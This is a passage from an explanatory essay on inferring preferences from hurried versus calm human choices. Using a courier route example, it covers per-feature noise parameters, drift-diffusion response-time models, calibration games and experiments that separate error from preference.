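Lerner also describes a method by Beliaev and colleagues (2022) that estimates how expert each demonstrator is in each state. It represents demonstrators and states as points in a shared space and measures expertise by how well the two match. It did better than earlier imitation methods in gridworlds, robotic manipulation and chess endgames. It models less expert demonstrators as mixing the best policy with random actions, so their errors don't depend on the stakes, much as in the trembling-hand model. The method could treat a hurried courier as a less expert one. But it learns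 a policy rather than a reward, so it would not show how to trade minutes for hazard on a different map.

Horter and colleagues, whose method lowers β for comparisons of a language model's answers that look biased, calculate it as

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − D)))

where D is a second model's estimate of the probability that a bias shaped the choice, and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes the threshold. They tested this on simulated labels that preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model trained with the varying β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. The same model managed 42.4% before this training, and only about 2% after training with a fixed or random β.

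The improvement comes from the second model's judgement, not from the pattern of choices. When three labels in four favour the biased answer, the learned reward can favour the other answer only if the labels for that answer have an average β more than three times as high. The gain over a fixed β was at most 1 percentage point for types of bias that the second model recognised less than 55% of the time, and over 80 points for types it recognised more than 85% of the time. A similar model for couriers might lower β whenever someone took a dangerous road in a hurry. The inferred hazard weight would then rise, but only because the model had already classified those trips as mistakes.

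In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pay little attention to its distance from a laptop. Their method finds features that vary widely across demonstrations and compares that variation with simulations in which a policy either pursues the feature or ignores it. The robot then says which features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account.

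The final fit uses one reward for both batches of demonstrations but gives neglected features a different β in each batch. This avoids treating the original neglect as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. The method sets these βs according to which features it identified as neglected, instead of estimating them along with the reward. In a simulated task and a study with a real robot arm, the targeted requests led to better rewards than random requests or simply collecting more demonstrations.

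Giving hazard its own β would have the same effect as assuming that the courier notices only part of the danger, and choices alone can't distinguish that from caring less about it. New demonstrations can help separate the two. If a courier avoids dangerous junctions after being reminded to think about them, inattention becomes a more plausible explanation for the earlier trips. This isn't proof, because a reminder about safety may also make people act more cautiously than they want to.

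Merker and colleagues compare two states of attention, not two deadlines. A limited search found no study that collected demonstrations of the same task with and without a deadline, then fitted one shared reward and a separate β for each condition. The closest data probably come from Olschewski and Rieskamp, who estimated risk preferences and noise together from choices the same people made with and without time pressure. Those were single choices between gambles, so they do not show whether the joint fit works when each action affects the next decision.

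## Response times, calibration tasks and experiments that could separate error from preference

A learner that sees only choices often has to assume whether hurry changed the courier's β or the courier's weights. It can test some of these assumptions with other evidence, such as response times or the courier's behavior in tasks designed for the purpose.

### Evidence accumulating towards a decision

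Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model. The person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better, starting from zero. The total moves towards the better option at an average rate v, which depends on the difference in value. When the total reaches a or −a, the person stops and takes the corresponding option. The threshold a measures caution, because someone with a higher threshold waits for more evidence.

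If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the model gives

log-odds of the better option = 2 × v × a

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(v × a)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, the choice probabilities match the usual model of noisy comparisons, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options.

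Suppose each unit of value adds 0.5 to v. For the calm courier, the safe route is better by 2 units, so v is 1, and a threshold of 1 gives the familiar β of 1.

| Courier | v | a | Takes the safe route | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Half the caution | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| Half the value difference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |

The last two couriers make the same choices, but the less cautious one decides four times as fast. That courier stops early, when chance still has a large influence on the total evidence. For the other courier, the value difference is halved, so evidence builds up slowly and decisions take longer than when the courier is calm.

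On these two roads, a hazard weight of 1.67, a time weight of 1.25 and an expected lateness cost of 1 would each halve the value difference. All three changes should slow decisions, while reduced caution should speed them up. Decision times for one pair of routes are therefore enough to separate reduced caution from these other changes.

If each safe choice counts as 1 and each fast one as −1, the mean choice divided by the mean time equals v/a, and half the log-odds of a safe choice equals v × a. For the less cautious courier, these are 0.46/0.23 = 2 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives v² = 1, and dividing the second by the first gives a² = 0.25, so v is still 1 and caution, a, has halved to 0.5.

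Recorded times also include the time needed to see the options and press a button. When Li and colleagues fitted the model to 42 people choosing between food gambles, this extra time ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds. If it is 0.5 seconds for the courier and the learner treats it as deliberation, a drop in caution alone will make v appear to fall by 28%, so part of the lost caution will look like a weaker preference.

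Quick decisions also aren't necessarily careless. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, warn against assuming that faster types of decision are intuitive. In the model, a calm courier facing an advantage of 10 decides in 0.2 seconds on average and is almost never wrong, so an analyst who discarded the quickest choices as hasty would lose some of the clearest preferences.

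### Overlooked hazards and habits

Decision times can't show whether a courier overlooked a hazard or didn't mind it. Both lower v, so they can produce the same decision times as well as the same choices. Similarly, a distracted courier who gets half as much evidence from each unit of value looks the same as one who cares half as much about everything.

Recording what the courier looks at may help. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that people under time pressure gather less information, gather it faster and evaluate only some of the options' characteristics. If a phone shows a road's hazard rating only when the courier taps it, the company can tell whether the courier saw the rating. But a courier who doesn't mind danger has less reason to tap. Showing the rating automatically on a random half of trips would be a better test, because seeing it should make little difference to the choices of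 a courier who doesn't care about danger.

Response times may also indicate habit. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, in the simple model, choice and decision time are independent once v and a are fixed. Wrong choices should therefore take as long as right ones, on average. A habit could act as a head start towards the main road, so that a courier chooses it more quickly. If a hurried courier takes less time to choose the fast route than the safe one, the simple model is missing something, and habit is one possible explanation.

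### Learning rewards from choices and times

Response times can be useful even without the drift-diffusion model. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) studied what can be inferred from them when the shape of the noise in people's choices is unknown. Suppose the value difference favours the safe route by 1 on 60% of trips and the fast route by 4 on the rest. The courier usually takes the safe route, although the fast one is better by 1 on average. If larger differences lead to quicker decisions, the courier will decide more quickly when choosing the fast route.

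Their condition for inferring a preference for the safe route is that, within any time limit, the courier has chosen it at least as often as the fast route. The example fails this condition because the earliest choices are all for the fast route, so the learner should draw no conclusion. When the data meet the condition, the learner can infer which option is better on average, but not the trade-off ratio. That average would also include any steady habit or misjudgement.

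Li and colleagues estimate the weights from the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time. This helps most when preferences are strong. At β = 1, the courier chooses correctly 99.8% of the time when the better option has an advantage of 6, and more than 99.99% when the advantage is 10. It would take hundreds of choices to tell these two advantages apart from choices alone, but the mean decision times also differ, at 0.33 and 0.20 seconds.

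They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person in three sets of human data, including the food gambles and a snack task with 31 people, then tested the method on choices and response times simulated from those models. Learners that used response times were consistently less likely to pick the wrong option as a person's favourite than learners that used only choices. The tests therefore show how much response times help if the drift-diffusion model is right.

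Hurry creates a new problem for this method because the ratio it uses equals v/a. Halving a halves the weights that a learner infers from choices but doubles the weights it infers from v/a. For the company whose calm trips differ only in time and whose hurried trips differ only in hazard, suppose hurry halves β entirely by reducing caution, a. If the true trade-off between hazard and time is 2, a learner that ignores pressure would infer 1 from the choices and 4 from v/a.

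Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to data that the learner doesn't choose for itself and to rewards represented by neural networks. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that a choice-only method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows far more slowly. Their method also did better in a test on text-to-image preferences, but the choices and times were again simulated.

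Echenique and colleagues used recorded response times from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They pooled the choices without identifying who made them and tried to recover the group's average weights, which they had calculated separately from each person's choices. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) between the estimated and target weights was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them.

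That difference corresponds to an error of about 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. If the true trade-off ratio is 2, the smaller error could give an estimate of 1.7 or 2.4, and the larger one 1.5 or 2.7. But the method assumes that everyone shares one threshold, and hurry would break that assumption unless the learner estimated a separate threshold for hurried trips.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a reward model that adapts to a new person from a few examples of their choices, without retraining. They prove that the model can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited choices, and that adding response times removes this limitation. They also report substantial improvements on human data. But the proof covers a simplified, single-layer transformer, and the limitation seems to come from that design, because under the Boltzmann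 model they assume, unlimited choices between suitably varied options determine a person's weights when β is fixed.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure with real response times. Its method uses only the order of response times, treating faster choices as stronger preferences. It compares times within groups, such as choices by the same person, because some people are slower than others. With simulated times, it matched a choice-only method using 61–83% of the data. Response times did not help when 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured how long the choices took.

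A company using this method would have to rank calm and hurried choices separately. Otherwise, the learner would treat the choices a courier rushed most as the courier's strongest preferences.

### Timing decisions on the road

All these methods require the times at which deliberation began and ended. An experiment can record when the options appear on a screen and when the person presses a key. But a courier approaching a fork may have picked the route at the depot, reconsidered it in traffic or never thought of the fork as a choice.

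The time between forks mostly depends on distance, traffic and speed. A driver may slow down before a turn out of hesitation or care, and the learner already counts those seconds against the trip. On a long drive, the driver also makes many overlapping decisions about speed, lanes and gaps, and there is no obvious way to divide the time among them.

The company could instead show couriers two routes on a phone before they leave and time how long they take to choose. This would give a clean measurement, but of a different behaviour, because it leaves out the mistakes people make at the fork.

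### Calibration tasks at each level of pressure

Ghosal and colleagues used calibration tasks, in which the learner already knows the reward. These tasks could also measure β at different levels of time pressure.

Suppose couriers play a route-choosing game that deducts 1 point per minute and 2 per unit of hazard, and pays them according to their score. When the better route scores 2 points higher, a courier picks it 88 times out of 100 with unlimited time and 73 times out of 100 with three seconds to choose. Dividing the log-odds by the 2-point difference gives a β of 1.0 with unlimited time (95% interval roughly 0.7 to 1.3) and 0.5 with three seconds (roughly 0.3 to 0.7).

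The learner can then divide the effective weights from real trips by the β from the game at the same level of pressure. If the hurried courier's effective weights are 0.5 for time and 1 for hazard, a β of 0.5 implies that the underlying weights are still 1 and 2. If β had stayed at 1, the same trips would imply that the courier cared half as much about both.

Calibration can also help detect overlooked hazards. The game's rules fix the correct hazard weight at 2. If hurried players act as if it were 1.67 but still weight minutes correctly, they are probably overlooking some of the hazard, because the payments haven't changed.

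The calibration is useful only if the errors carry over from the game to the road. Adding up points may be easier than judging a junction, and players may forget the rules, a problem they don't have when following their own priorities. A player who cares less about money when rushed would also appear to have a lower β. Ghosal and colleagues say they put simplicity ahead of practicality when choosing their calibration procedure.

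A weaker assumption is that only the ratio of hurried to calm β carries over from the game to the road. The road might be harder than the game at every level of pressure, while three seconds still halves β in both. The company could test this with several games that have different weights, checking whether the ratio from one predicts behaviour in the others. Agreement between games would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the ratio holds on the road.

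### Worse routes, random deadlines and second answers

Some errors are visible without knowing the courier's weights. If one route takes 12 minutes with a hazard of 3 and another takes 10 minutes with a hazard of 1, the first is worse for anyone who dislikes delay and danger. For the calm courier it is worse by 6, so even with β halved the courier would choose it on only about 5% of trips. The trembling-hand model predicts 27%.

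Including a few such choices would therefore help identify what kind of noise time pressure adds. They could also reveal a habit if the courier's usual road is sometimes the worse one. But these choices are easy, so a courier who makes few mistakes on them might still be unreliable when the faster road is less safe. The courier might also prefer the road that looks worse for a reason missing from the data, such as a place to stop for coffee.

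The experimenter should assign deadlines at random. On ordinary days, couriers may be hurried because of extra parcels or rain, and cautious couriers may avoid tight schedules. Assigning the deadline by coin flip before each trip removes these differences on average, provided the analyst keeps a record of trips where the courier ran out of time. The instructions should differ only in the deadline, because Spiliopoulos and Ortmann cite evidence that people behave differently when they merely believe they are short of time.

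Asking the same question again without a decision deadline can show which choices people would change. If the only effect of hurry were to halve β, and the two answers were independent, about 24 of every 100 hurried choices would switch from the fast route to the safe one, and about 9 would switch the other way. A learner that treated only the first group as corrections would overstate the courier's caution.

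The second question must keep the same penalty for lateness. Otherwise, a courier who sensibly took the fast route to arrive by noon would switch to the safe one, and the first answer would look like a mistake. People may also repeat an answer just to be consistent. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe experiments that collect provisional choices throughout deliberation, which can show whether and when a person changes their mind.

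### Varying thinking time and the cost of lateness separately

Real deadlines both limit the time to choose and penalize late arrival, and a two-by-two experiment in a simulator could separate these effects. The courier would have either three seconds or unlimited time to choose between the original two routes. Independently, the parcel would either have no deadline or have a one-in-five chance of arriving late by the safe route, with a penalty of 5 for lateness. The delivery clock would start after the choice, so thinking would not make the parcel later.

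The expected cost of lateness is then 1. For a courier who starts with weights of 1 and 2 and a β of 1, each row below gives the safe route's share under one account of what pressure does. In every row but the last, the courier weighs the lateness cost correctly.

| What pressure does | Unlimited time, no lateness cost | 3 seconds, no lateness cost | Unlimited time, lateness cost | 3 seconds, lateness cost |
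|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only raises the cost of lateness | 88% | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Short thinking time halves β | 88% | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Short thinking time hides a sixth of the hazard | 88% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Short thinking time lowers the hazard weight to 1.67 | 88% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Lateness feels twice as costly as it is | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |

We need the final column to distinguish noise from an error in one direction. A lower β weakens the courier's response to everything, including the lateness cost, but missing a hazard doesn't weaken the response to lateness. If the true share is 62%, it would take about 100 choices in that condition to favour 62% over 50% by 20 to 1. A strong habit or very shallow planning could push the share below 50% in the second column, which noise alone can't do with two options.

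The two middle rows are identical, so this experiment can't distinguish a courier who misses the hazard from one who minds it less. That would require the calibration game or the automatic hazard ratings. Decision times would add a check in the third column. A courier who weighs the lateness cost should take the safe route 73% of the time and decide in 0.92 seconds on average. One who ignores the cost but becomes hasty could take the safe route just as often but decide in 0.23 seconds.

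Spiliopoulos and Ortmann recommend varying both time pressure and task difficulty, but they caution that it can be hard to identify how several processes combine, even with response times. For the courier, varying difficulty means including more than one pair of routes. They also point out that an experiment with no stated time limit may still have an unstated one. Participants who want to go home also have a reason to hurry, so the session should last equally long however quickly they answer. A third group with a compulsory wait would show whether enforced reflection changes choices further, as it seemed to in the Austrian experiment on losses.

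### Whether the calm answer should be the standard

These experiments can show how hurried answers differ from calm ones, but treating the calm answer as the true preference requires a further assumption. The usual argument for that assumption is that people with more time can consider more of the consequences. Some laws are based on this reasoning. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann mention cooling-off periods that let consumers cancel impulse purchases, and waiting periods that have reduced divorce rates. The lower divorce rates show that people decide differently after a delay, but not that the later decision is better.

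One objection is that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued this from cases where the form of the question changes the answer. In a well-known example, people choose a bet with a likely small prize over a long shot with a large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the long shot. They can do this without time pressure, so asking them at a calm moment may not reveal one fixed trade-off ratio.

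The company can check how much this matters. Suppose a calm courier's route choices imply a ratio of 1.5 minutes per unit of hazard, but the courier says they would give up 2.5 minutes to avoid a unit. The 9-minute detour that removes 5 units of hazard is worth taking only if the ratio is above 1.8, so the robot's decision would depend on which question the company had asked. If both calm methods gave ratios above 1.8 and hurried choices gave 1.2, the way preferences are constructed would matter much less than whether the company relied on calm or hurried judgement.

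The objection applies to hurried answers too, so it gives no reason to prefer them. A better reason to take them seriously is that the courier at the fork may know something the courier at the depot didn't, for example that the road is icy or that the customer is waiting outside in the rain. The learner should add these facts to the description of the trip where it can, then get a calm judgement about the same situation.

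The company could also ask couriers which of their own answers a robot should follow. Asking only when they are calm would favour calm judgement, so it would be fairer to ask during hurried shifts as well. If a courier who is running late still says "use the route I'd pick with time to think", that would be much stronger support for following the calm answers.
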